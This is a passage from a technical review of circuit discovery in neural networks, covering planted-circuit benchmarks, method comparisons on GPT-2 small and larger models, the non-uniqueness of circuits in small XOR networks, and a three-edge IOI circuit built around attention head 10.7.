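| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

The fast version took less than a second and found smaller circuits, but most of them failed somewhere in the region. They are smaller because the test was weaker, so the difference in size is not an optimality gap of the slow version. The network that took 50 minutes has only 72 filters, while GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

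A larger circuit can also do worse. When Hadad and colleagues searched the digit network with zero ablation, the circuits averaged 20.0 neurons, but only 58% of them stayed within tolerance when the ablated neurons took values from nearby images. Searching with those values instead of zeros gave circuits that averaged 17.0 neurons, all of which stayed within tolerance.

### Planted circuits

Another approach is to build a network around a known circuit and see whether a discovery method recovers it. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which connections the program uses. Miller and colleagues' ablation example used such a transformer. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly. This is a useful check of the method, but compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones.

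InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers that learn their planted circuits through training, which makes them somewhat more realistic. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used 17 InterpBench tasks, including a version of IOI. They measured the structural Hamming distance, which here is the number of edges to add or remove to turn the discovered circuit into the planted one. The distance averaged 3.61 for EAP and 2.98 for EAP-IG.

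CircuitLasso, the paper's own method, averaged a distance of 3.16. It records activations on ordinary inputs and uses sparse linear regression to predict the activations of later components from those of earlier ones, without intervening on the model. On 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks, its distance was identical to EAP-IG's.

Most of the errors were missing edges (72% for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for CircuitLasso), so the discovered circuits were usually smaller than the planted ones. But a missing edge is not necessarily a mistake, because the planted circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit or the only one.

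Distance from the planted circuit measures agreement with the design, and faithfulness needs a separate test. Suppose, for example, that the designer of the XOR network had intended it to compute $x_2$ from $v_2$ and $v_4$, and that a search returned $\{v_1\}$. The search would have found the smallest circuit, but that circuit's distance from the planted one would be 3, for two missing components and one extra. The correct answer can also depend on the ablation, as it does in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer.

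Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a planted IOI circuit, but they evaluated each method's ranking of the edges instead of a finished circuit. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the planted circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 |
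| Mask training (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 |
| Random ranking, average of three | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Surprisingly, exact patching came last. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it was slow and they ran it on fewer examples, or because it measures each edge in isolation. Using fewer examples seems insufficient as an explanation, since extra noise should bring the score closer to 0.5, and a score of 0.28 means the method tended to rank the planted edges below the others. Yet exact patching gave the most faithful circuits of the methods compared for IOI on the ordinary GPT-2 small, so in this case success on a planted circuit was a poor predictor of faithfulness in a trained model.

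### Comparisons with the smallest circuit found so far

The smallest faithful circuit can be no larger than any faithful circuit already found. If one method finds a circuit with 2,000 edges and another finds one with 155 that passes the same test, the first circuit is at least 1,845 edges larger than necessary.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, provides such comparisons for ten behaviours of GPT-2 small. MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy, a network that decides which edges to remove next, on many behaviours at once. The idea is to reuse the policy on new behaviours instead of starting a search from scratch. Khadka compared it with ACDC and with EAP-IG followed by greedy growth from the output. The measure of faithfulness was

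$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{D_{\mathrm{cut}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{cut}}$ is the divergence from the full model when every edge is ablated. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. For EAP-IG it gives the better result from two versions, one with scores based on logit difference and one with scores based on KL divergence.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG with greedy growth | MechRL |
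|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Choosing a later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | more than 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Capital cities | 113 (reached 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |
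| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on eight of the ten behaviours. Khadka says nine, which is correct in comparison with MechRL, but EAP-IG's circuit for acronyms was three edges smaller than ACDC's. That difference means little, because ACDC's circuit was slightly more faithful (0.94 against 0.91).

The gap for EAP-IG was large on some behaviours and small on others. Its circuit for choosing a later year was 1.2 times the size of ACDC's, but its circuit for the opposite syllogism was about 13 times the size. On the simple syllogism, it had not reached the target with 3,000 edges, almost 28 times as many as ACDC needed. EAP-IG's circuit sizes are all round numbers, presumably because Khadka tested only certain sizes, so some of its circuits might have reached the target with somewhat fewer edges. This could not explain differences as large as those for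 the syllogisms.

ACDC's own gap remains unknown. Khadka tried only three thresholds, and most of the resulting circuits exceeded the target faithfulness, so it may have been possible to remove more edges. Testing three thresholds also does not establish Khadka's conclusion that ACDC cannot find a faithful circuit for capital cities at any threshold. A lower threshold would keep more edges, and faithful circuits do exist for this behaviour, since EAP-IG's circuit reached 0.92. All these results come from only 20 pairs of prompts per behaviour.

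Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small that were as faithful as those from earlier methods but had less than half as many edges. By that measure, the earlier circuits were at least twice as large as necessary. Khadka did not test Edge Pruning, so some of ACDC's circuits in the table may be too large by a similar factor.

Another of Khadka's experiments isolates the part of the gap that comes from the search. The policy was not originally trained on seven of the ten behaviours. For each of these seven, Khadka compared continuing to train the existing policy with training a new one from random initial weights, using the same candidate edges, target and settings. The new policy had more than twice as many training iterations, but on six of the seven behaviours its circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large, at similar or lower faithfulness. The same candidate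 edges contained smaller circuits, so neither the edge scores that produced the candidates nor the target can explain the excess.

On nine of the ten behaviours, MechRL's circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit made of the same number of top-ranked edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in MechRL's circuit ranked too low to appear in the top-ranked circuit. Deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, so the ranking had placed some important edges too low.

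MechRL's circuits are still much larger than ACDC's on most behaviours. The policy takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC. But training the policy took about 600,000 forward passes, and training it further for each new behaviour took about 40,000.

### Benchmark scores

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also covers larger models. Its main score is CMD, which cannot be negative and is ideally 0. A method's score is therefore an upper limit on its gap, and the difference between that score and the best known score is a lower limit.

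The table combines results from Mueller and colleagues with those from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* summarises. The last column gives scores on a set of difficult school science questions. A dash means no published score.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Science, Llama-3.1 |
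|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Edge Pruning, starting from EAP-IG scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Average of EAP, both EAP-IG versions and Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
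| Integer program with filters | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

For IOI in GPT-2 small, every method except the random ranking has a CMD within 0.03 of the optimum, but CMD is insensitive to differences between small circuits. If a method's circuits failed completely at sizes up to 1% of the edges and were perfect at all larger sizes, its CMD would be about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, which is more than ACDC's circuits contained for eight of Khadka's ten behaviours. A method can therefore have a low CMD even if its circuits are several times larger than necessary.

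The other columns leave more room for improvement. On the science questions, the best score is 0.18, and the activation version of EAP-IG is at least 0.19 worse than the best achievable score. Exact patching has a gap of at least 0.48 for IOI in Qwen-2.5, although it was among the best methods for the same task in GPT-2 small. No method in the table is best in all five columns.

The benchmark's other score is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. It has no known upper limit, so comparing methods gives only a lower bound on the gap. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG over inputs scored 1.85 and the average of four methods scored 2.43, so EAP-IG fell short of the optimum by at least 0.58.

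### Exact selection with approximate scores

To find out how much the selection of edges contributes to the gap, one can take their scores as given and solve the selection problem exactly. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this with an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and whole-number variables. If $a_e$ is the score of edge *e*, and $x_e$ is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if not, the program is

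$$\max_x \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k, \quad x_e \in \{0, 1\}$$

Further constraints require every component in the circuit except the input and output to have an incoming and an outgoing edge. In the earlier example with two routes, the program would choose the route through A, with a total score of 6, whereas greedy growth chose the route through B, with a total of 5.

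A solver can find the best solution to this problem, but the sum of the scores only approximates faithfulness, because it ignores interactions between edges.

In early experiments, Nikankin and colleagues found that the program achieved much higher total scores than greedy growth, but that its circuits were not significantly more faithful. The table gives CMD on the validation data, with both methods using the same kind of edge scores.

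| Task and model | Greedy growth | Integer program |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.0411 | 0.0370 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0242 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0646 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1348 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1253 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0477 |

The program did better in three cases and worse in the other three. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the EAP-IG scores differ from the edges' true importance, and that better scores could make exact selection more useful. But more accurate scores for single edges may not be enough, given how badly exact patching did on Qwen-2.5.

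The scores are also unstable. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed them on ten random samples of the data, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. Removing edges with uncertain scores reduced CMD for IOI in Gemma-2 from 0.0564 to 0.0350, but raised it in Qwen-2.5 from 0.0254 to 0.2849.

A simpler change sometimes helped more than exact optimisation. Nikankin and colleagues reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and chose the rest by absolute score. With greedy growth, this reduced CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small to 0.0221, compared with 0.0370 for the integer program. They had to tune the share separately for each model and task.

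On the public test data, combining the program with this rule improved on ordinary greedy growth in four of the six cases, by less than 0.003 each time. It was worse in the other two, by 0.003 and 0.010. The program also becomes slow as the number of edges grows, so it was tested on only some of the benchmark's models and tasks.

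## What non-uniqueness means, and the count in networks small enough to enumerate

Even a search that always found the smallest possible circuit might have several to choose from. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to try every candidate explanation, counted those that passed the same tests, and found a great many. They borrowed their central question from statistics, where researchers ask whether the data could ever single out one answer.

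### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Suppose each measurement is the sum of two unknown constants, *a* and *b*, plus random noise. The sum *a* + *b* is identifiable, because with enough measurements we could learn that it is, say, 5. The individual constants are not, because we could not tell whether *a* is 2 or 4 from any number of measurements.

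The textbook case comes from economics. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces it to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Each observed price and quantity depends on both supply and demand, so these observations alone don't determine either curve.

The notes *Rothenberg (1971)* define identifiability formally. Let $F(S)$ be the distribution of data that a hypothesis $S$ implies. Two hypotheses $S$ and $S'$ are observationally equivalent if $F(S) = F(S')$, and $S$ is identifiable if no other admissible hypothesis is equivalent to it.

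For a neural network, the data are the results of experiments on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the error of an explanation *e* as

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Here *q* is an experiment, *q*(*N*) is its result on the network *N*, $S_e(q)$ is the result that the explanation *e* predicts, and *D* measures the discrepancy between the two results. For circuit faithfulness, the explanations are subgraphs, each experiment ablates everything outside one subgraph, and *D* is the KL divergence. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, ignoring differences agreed not to matter. If several candidates have zero error, further experiments can rule some of them out. Allowing more kinds of explanation can add candidates with zero error but can't remove any.

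A logic gate with two inputs has only four possible input pairs, so one can test a small network that computes it on all of them. If several circuits still match the network perfectly, the criteria do not determine a single circuit, and repeating the same experiments on more data will not break the tie.

### Four ways in which explanations differ

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they account for the same behaviour and meet the same criteria, but describe a different algorithm or put it in a different place. It helps to separate four cases:

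- Different edges: two circuits use the same neurons for the same steps but include different connections between them.
- Different location: the same algorithm runs in different components. In the six-component XOR network described earlier, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ both compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and combine them.
- Different algorithm: in that network, $\{v_1\}$ simply copies $x_2$ and never uses $x_1$.
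- Different level of description: "the network adds two numbers" and "the network adds them digit by digit, carrying where necessary" can both be true, since the longer account fills in the details of the shorter one.

A difference in level is therefore not evidence of non-uniqueness. A difference in edges may be trivial, if the extra edges carry no information, or it may mean that information takes a different route.

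### Every circuit in an XOR network

The main experiments used multilayer perceptrons trained on logic gates, mostly XOR. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in each network, ran each circuit in isolation, and compared its output with the network's. They then looked for explanations in two ways, each corresponding to a common strategy in interpretability.

The first strategy, "where-then-what", finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then interprets it by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. The neurons' activations, translated into 0s and 1s, have to agree with those gates.

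The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that implements it. The test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a form of activation patching. Researchers set an intermediate variable of the algorithm to the value it has on another input. They make the corresponding change in the network by copying the activations from that input for the neurons that supposedly represent the variable. IIA is the share of these experiments in which the algorithm and the network produce the same output.

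In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 altogether. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for ways to map them onto the network. They found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms fitted the network, and a single algorithm fitted in several places, so neither strategy gave a unique answer at any stage.

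The IIA result is harder to dismiss because IIA measures whether the algorithm predicts the effects of interventions in the complete network. A circuit run in isolation can match the network's outputs for reasons unrelated to how the network computes them.

### How one circuit can have many interpretations

A blog post about this research, *Paper Spotlight* (2025), gives an example that is easy to check by hand. A network with two inputs has three hidden neurons. Neuron $h_1$ is on if $x_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is on if $x_2$ is 1, and $h_3$ is on only if both are. The output is on if

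$$h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which makes it the XOR of the inputs. Removing any connection with a non-zero weight breaks the network, and so does removing any combination of them. It therefore has just one circuit, apart from two idle connections whose weight is zero. Yet there are at least two ways to describe what this circuit does.

One description uses $a_1 = h_1 - h_3$ ("$x_1$ but not $x_2$") and $a_2 = h_2 - h_3$ ("$x_2$ but not $x_1$"). The output is on if $a_1 + a_2 > 1/2$, so the output computes $a_1$ OR $a_2$. The other uses $b_1 = 1 - h_3$ ("not both") and $b_2 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ ("at least one"). The output is on if $b_1 + b_2 > 3/2$, so the output computes $b_1$ AND $b_2$.

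| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $a_1, a_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Interchange interventions can't distinguish between the two descriptions. The inequalities for the *a*'s and the *b*'s are the same inequality, rearranged. The output neuron returns the OR of whatever 0s and 1s an experimenter assigns to $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the AND of whatever the experimenter assigns to $b_1$ and $b_2$, so both descriptions have perfect IIA.

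The two descriptions are different algorithms by the standard Sun and Toneva propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, which is that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are. Another XOR network has only two hidden neurons, one for "$x_1$ but not $x_2$" and one for "$x_2$ but not $x_1$". It implements the OR description. But both neurons are off when the inputs are both 0 and also when they are both 1, so nothing after them could compute "at least one", and the AND description is false of this network.

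The three-neuron network contains both pairs of quantities, so a description of it using either pair is true. The descriptions conflict when someone calls one of them *the* algorithm.

Assigning a gate to each neuron separately also allows multiple interpretations, for three reasons. First, activations are continuous, so one must choose a threshold above which an activation counts as a logical 1. A neuron whose activations on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2 is an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2, as long as the later neurons can be interpreted to match.

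Second, some combinations of signals never occur. The output neuron in the three-neuron example receives three signals, which have eight possible combinations, but only four arise from real inputs. A gate could output 0 or 1 for each of the other four, so 16 gates fit what the neuron does on real inputs. An experimenter could find out which gate the neuron computes by forcing the hidden neurons into the missing combinations. For instance, the output would be on if the first two neurons were forced on and the third off.

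Third, one can reverse the labels. "Neuron $h_3$ computes AND" and "neuron $h_3$ computes NAND, where 0 means on" state the same fact. With two labellings for each of the three hidden neurons and 16 gates for the output, this small circuit has 8 × 16 = 128 consistent interpretations. Many of these don't meaningfully conflict, so a large count overstates the disagreement. The count also grows quickly, since nine independent two-way choices give 512 interpretations, close to the average that Méloux and colleagues found.

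More flexible mappings make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any function of the activations, however complicated, can represent a variable of the algorithm, then under mild conditions any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network. Its experiments achieved near-perfect IIA even with randomly initialised networks, including on the IOI task. Allowing only linear functions avoids this result, but is justified only if the network represents the relevant features linearly.

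### Wider networks, several tasks and a digit classifier

The number of explanations grows steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 2 neurons to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Part of this growth is inevitable, because a wider network offers more candidates. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output has 10 connections if each hidden layer has 2 neurons and 40 if each has 5. The number of subsets of connections then grows from 1,024 to about 1.1 trillion. The rise in explanations means that a search has far more perfect answers to stop at, but it does not show that a randomly chosen circuit is more likely to work in a wide network.

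Networks trained on more than one logic gate, by contrast, had fewer explanations, though usually still more than one. This may be because learning more tasks leaves a network with less spare capacity, and so fewer interchangeable neurons.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, studied more systematically when equivalent circuits arise. It also used small multilayer perceptrons and Boolean tasks, and varied how the networks were built and trained. Larger hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Uniqueness was only weakly correlated with methods that encourage sparsity, such as L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero. Training sparser networks may therefore do little to make circuits unique, although results on Boolean tasks may not carry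 over to language models.

Task complexity strongly predicted the number of pathways and circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits increased. The number of circuits is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms, since a network can have many circuits but only one pathway.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, a classifier of handwritten digits. They couldn't test all its circuits, so they enumerated only those in its small last layers and found 3,209 that worked. Keeping the earlier layers intact extends each of these to a circuit of the whole classifier with the same behaviour. So if the last layers have more than one explanation, the whole classifier does too. But the extended circuits aren't small, because they include all of the earlier layers. The result doesn't show how many sparse circuits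 the classifier has, or whether the earlier layers also have alternative circuits.

### Testing the count

Such large numbers might reflect how the networks were trained or how circuits were counted. The non-uniqueness persisted when Méloux and colleagues varied the length of training and the amount of noise in it. The blog post *How far can observation take us* replicated the basic finding with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. Even in an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, several circuits gave the right output on all four inputs.

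Four inputs with a yes-or-no output make an easy test, so the post also compared circuits on other inputs. In a network trained on noisy inputs, the two best circuits behaved similarly, even on inputs far from the training data, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). In a network trained on almost exact inputs, they diverged, but no circuit was best on every test. One was more robust to noise, and another did better on distant inputs. Noise in training therefore affects how similar the competing circuits are, but neither network had a clear best circuit.

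The count also depends on the sparsity cut-off, the minimum share of the network that a circuit must leave out. In the six-component XOR network, limiting circuits to at most two components reduces the number of faithful circuits from eight to five. A stricter cut-off cannot raise the count, so any count made with a cut-off is a lower bound on the number of faithful circuits of all sizes.

Nested circuits can inflate the count. An idle connection, one that makes no difference, can be in or out of a circuit, so each one doubles the number of circuits. The three-neuron network above has two idle connections and therefore four perfect circuits, all with the same working parts. Twenty idle connections would turn one circuit into more than a million. But in the blog post's network, many of the perfect sets of neurons were not contained in one another, so discarding every circuit that contains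 a smaller perfect one would still leave several.

Choosing the sparsest circuit breaks the tie in the six-component network but not in the blog post's network, where two perfect circuits had the same neurons and the same number of connections but connected them differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a model with two minimal explanations that can be exchanged without changing the model, so any rule that treats the two alike must leave them tied. Finding a unique sparsest circuit also doesn't settle how to interpret it. The three-neuron network has one, but its interpretation remains ambiguous.

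Stricter causal tests are better at telling circuits apart. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a later post in the same series, patched activations between inputs in the XOR network, both inside and outside a circuit. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, which concern the effect of the circuit itself. Patching the rest of the network singled out one set of neurons. Circuits that connect those neurons differently still scored the same, perhaps because the tests patch whole neurons and these circuits all contain the same ones.

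Non-uniqueness is also not universal, even in language models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested whether any pair of attention heads was sufficient for the IOI task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differed only in their random seed. None of the 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small was sufficient; it needed three heads. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair was sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set of heads is unique. Larger sufficient sets that lack one or both of these heads may still exist, and identifying the pair does not determine which connections matter or what the heads compute.

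## Several circuits for one task in language models

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in their small networks, but a language model has far too many to list. Chen and colleagues therefore found one circuit in GPT-2 small and then looked for another that avoids its edges. They found two IOI circuits that share few edges and both choose the right name every time. However, the shared edges matter much more than their small number suggests.

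### A search that avoids edges already used

The search uses DiscoGP, the mask-training method described earlier, and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After each run, Chen and colleagues add a term to the training loss for the next one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here *R* is the set of edges already used, |*E*| is the number of edges in the graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability that edge *e* is open. The penalty discourages reuse without forbidding it. A used edge stays in the new circuit if removing it would raise the rest of the loss by more than it would lower the penalty, so edges that repeatedly reappear are probably hard to replace.

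For IOI, this procedure produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, each less than 4% of the graph. Both score 100%, giving the right name a higher probability than the repeated one on every test prompt. The test set contains only prompts that the full model gets right. Both circuits also pass a completeness test, since removing either one leaves a network that scores about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap (IoU) of 4.1%.

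### Comparison with chance

Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to what chance would produce. If both circuits were random selections from the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the expected number of shared edges would be

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32491} \approx 46$$

and the IoU would be about 1.9%. The real circuits share twice as many edges. The standard deviation for random selections is about 6.5 edges, so 96 is more than seven standard deviations above the expected number. The overlap is small, but chance does not explain it. The search was also under pressure to avoid the first circuit's edges, which suggests that some of them were difficult to do without.

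Idle edges could make the circuits look more different than they are. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an early version of the DiscoGP paper, note that training does not ensure that a circuit is connected, and suggest deleting edges that lead nowhere. Chen and colleagues did not do this before measuring overlap. If two circuits had the same 100 working edges, and each also had 1,100 idle edges chosen at random, they would share about 137 edges, for an IoU of 6%. Nobody has reported how many edges in the real circuits are idle.

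Counting components instead of edges gives a much higher overlap of 64%, partly because each circuit includes about 70% of the model's components. Two random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. The two circuits therefore differ mainly in how they connect the components. Most of the edges they share are in the early layers.

### Other tasks and 20 repeated runs

The same procedure found pairs of circuits with low overlap on eight other sets of prompts. Seven come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They test, for example, whether the model continues "Margaret is describing" with "herself" or "himself". In the eighth, the model completes Python documentation. The table also shows the overlap between two circuits from searches that differed only in their random seed, and the number of edges shared by all 20 circuits that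 Chen and colleagues found by repeating the penalised search.

| Task | Accuracy of the pair | IoU with penalty | IoU from seeds alone | Edges in all 20 circuits | Average circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 11 | 929 |
| BLiMP grammar prompts | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 37 | 759 |
| Gender of "herself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 15 | 765 |
| Number of "herself" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 10 | 621 |
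| Number of a noun ("these eyes") | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 | 431 |
| The same, irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 9 | 384 |
| The same, with an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 22 | 685 |
| The same, with both | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 25 | 786 |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 18 | 1,000 |

The penalty reduces the overlap between two runs from about 20% to between 4% and 11%, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The overlap between ordinary runs is therefore not good evidence that the method is converging on a single circuit.

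These overlaps are also well above chance. On the Python task, the circuits from the repeated runs had at most 1,275 edges. Two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 2%, compared with 11% for the pair in the table.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the 20 runs that circuits do not converge on a common core. For IOI, all 20 circuits share only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appear in at least one of them, or 0.15%. This ratio would almost always fall as runs are added, because each new circuit can only remove edges from the shared set and add edges to the combined set.

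The 20 circuits are much more similar than chance would predict. The expected number of edges common to 20 random circuits of this size is about 10^−26, and together they would use about 14,300 edges, almost twice as many as the real ones. The set of edges common to the real circuits shrank to 11 after 16 runs and stayed there for the remaining four, despite the penalty.

The results for Pythia-160m are similar but provide weaker evidence. The 20 penalised IOI circuits in that model share 39 edges and score only 80% on average, so many of them do not reproduce the behaviour well.

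### A three-edge circuit

All 20 IOI circuits share 11 edges, about 1% of each circuit's edges, that score over 90% when everything else in the model is set to zero. These 11 edges can therefore do most of the task alone, but counting edges gives them the same weight as any other 11.

Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, so Chen and colleagues could search them exhaustively for the most compact one that preserved performance. They found a circuit of just three edges that scores 86.7%:

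1. from the input to the MLP block in layer 0;
2. from that block to the value input of attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero);
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

The smallest known IOI circuit depends on head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified in 2022. In the full model, these heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues replaced head 10.7's direct contribution to the output, the right name's lead increased, so the head normally works against the right answer.

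McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that this head's main role is to suppress tokens that earlier components predict and that have already appeared in the text. They also examined the route that the three edges follow, from a token's embedding through the first MLP block and the head's value input to the logits. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that this route suppresses most.

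This suggests how the three-edge circuit produces the right name. The head's query and key inputs, which normally determine where it attends, are zero in the circuit, so it attends equally to every token. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, including two for "John" and one for "Mary". If full attention to a name would lower its logit by *s*, the head lowers John's by 2*s*/14 and Mary's by *s*/14. Mary's logit ends up *s*/14 higher than John's because her name occurs less often.

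In the full model, the same head would have the opposite effect. If it gave 60% of its attention to "Mary" and 10% to "John", it would lower Mary's logit by 0.6*s* and John's by 0.1*s*, reducing Mary's lead by 0.5*s*. Setting the query and key inputs to zero changes where the head attends, so a component that would otherwise make the right answer less likely produces it instead.

This account is an inference from the wiring and the head's known behaviour, but it would be easy to test. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with an extra sentence in the middle that repeats the correct name, so that both names occur twice. The full model still prefers the correct name on about 77% of these prompts, whereas a circuit that only counts names should score about 50%.

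### Whether zero ablation is too strict or misleading

Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation as the strictest available test. They compared the signals on each edge for clean and corrupted IOI prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They conclude that interchange ablation leaves most of the original information in place. In their tests, an ACDC circuit for IOI scored 51.6% under zero ablation, while circuits from DiscoGP scored 100%.

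Despite this high similarity, the replacement signals may no longer carry the answer. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.996 differ by about 9% of that length, and this difference may contain all the information about which name is right. Interchange ablation is meant to preserve everything except that information. A circuit may fail under zero ablation only because it lacks the parts that supply this constant background.

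Yavuz's test on capital cities, described earlier, illustrates the difference. Setting 12 neurons to zero weakened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zero ablation had removed a constant the model relied on. There was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

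Zero ablation can also make a circuit succeed by putting its components into a state they would not normally be in. The three-edge circuit's 86.7% accuracy is therefore good evidence that its edges can favour the right name, but weak evidence that the full model uses them to do so. Chen and colleagues argue that all their alternative circuits, unlike backup components that take over only after damage, are active in normal operation, but testing a circuit in isolation cannot establish this.

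### Whether the three edges are dispensable

Chen and colleagues argue that no part of even this small core is indispensable. They removed the core's edges from the full model and left all other edges active.

| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to first MLP block | 99.9% |
| First MLP block to head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
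| Any two of these | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They say the single removals show that the three-edge circuit works without any one of its edges. But those removals were made in the full model, where more than 32,000 other edges could compensate. On its own, the circuit is a chain of three edges, so removing any one cuts the only route from the input to the output. The output would then be the same for every prompt, and the circuit could do no better than guess.

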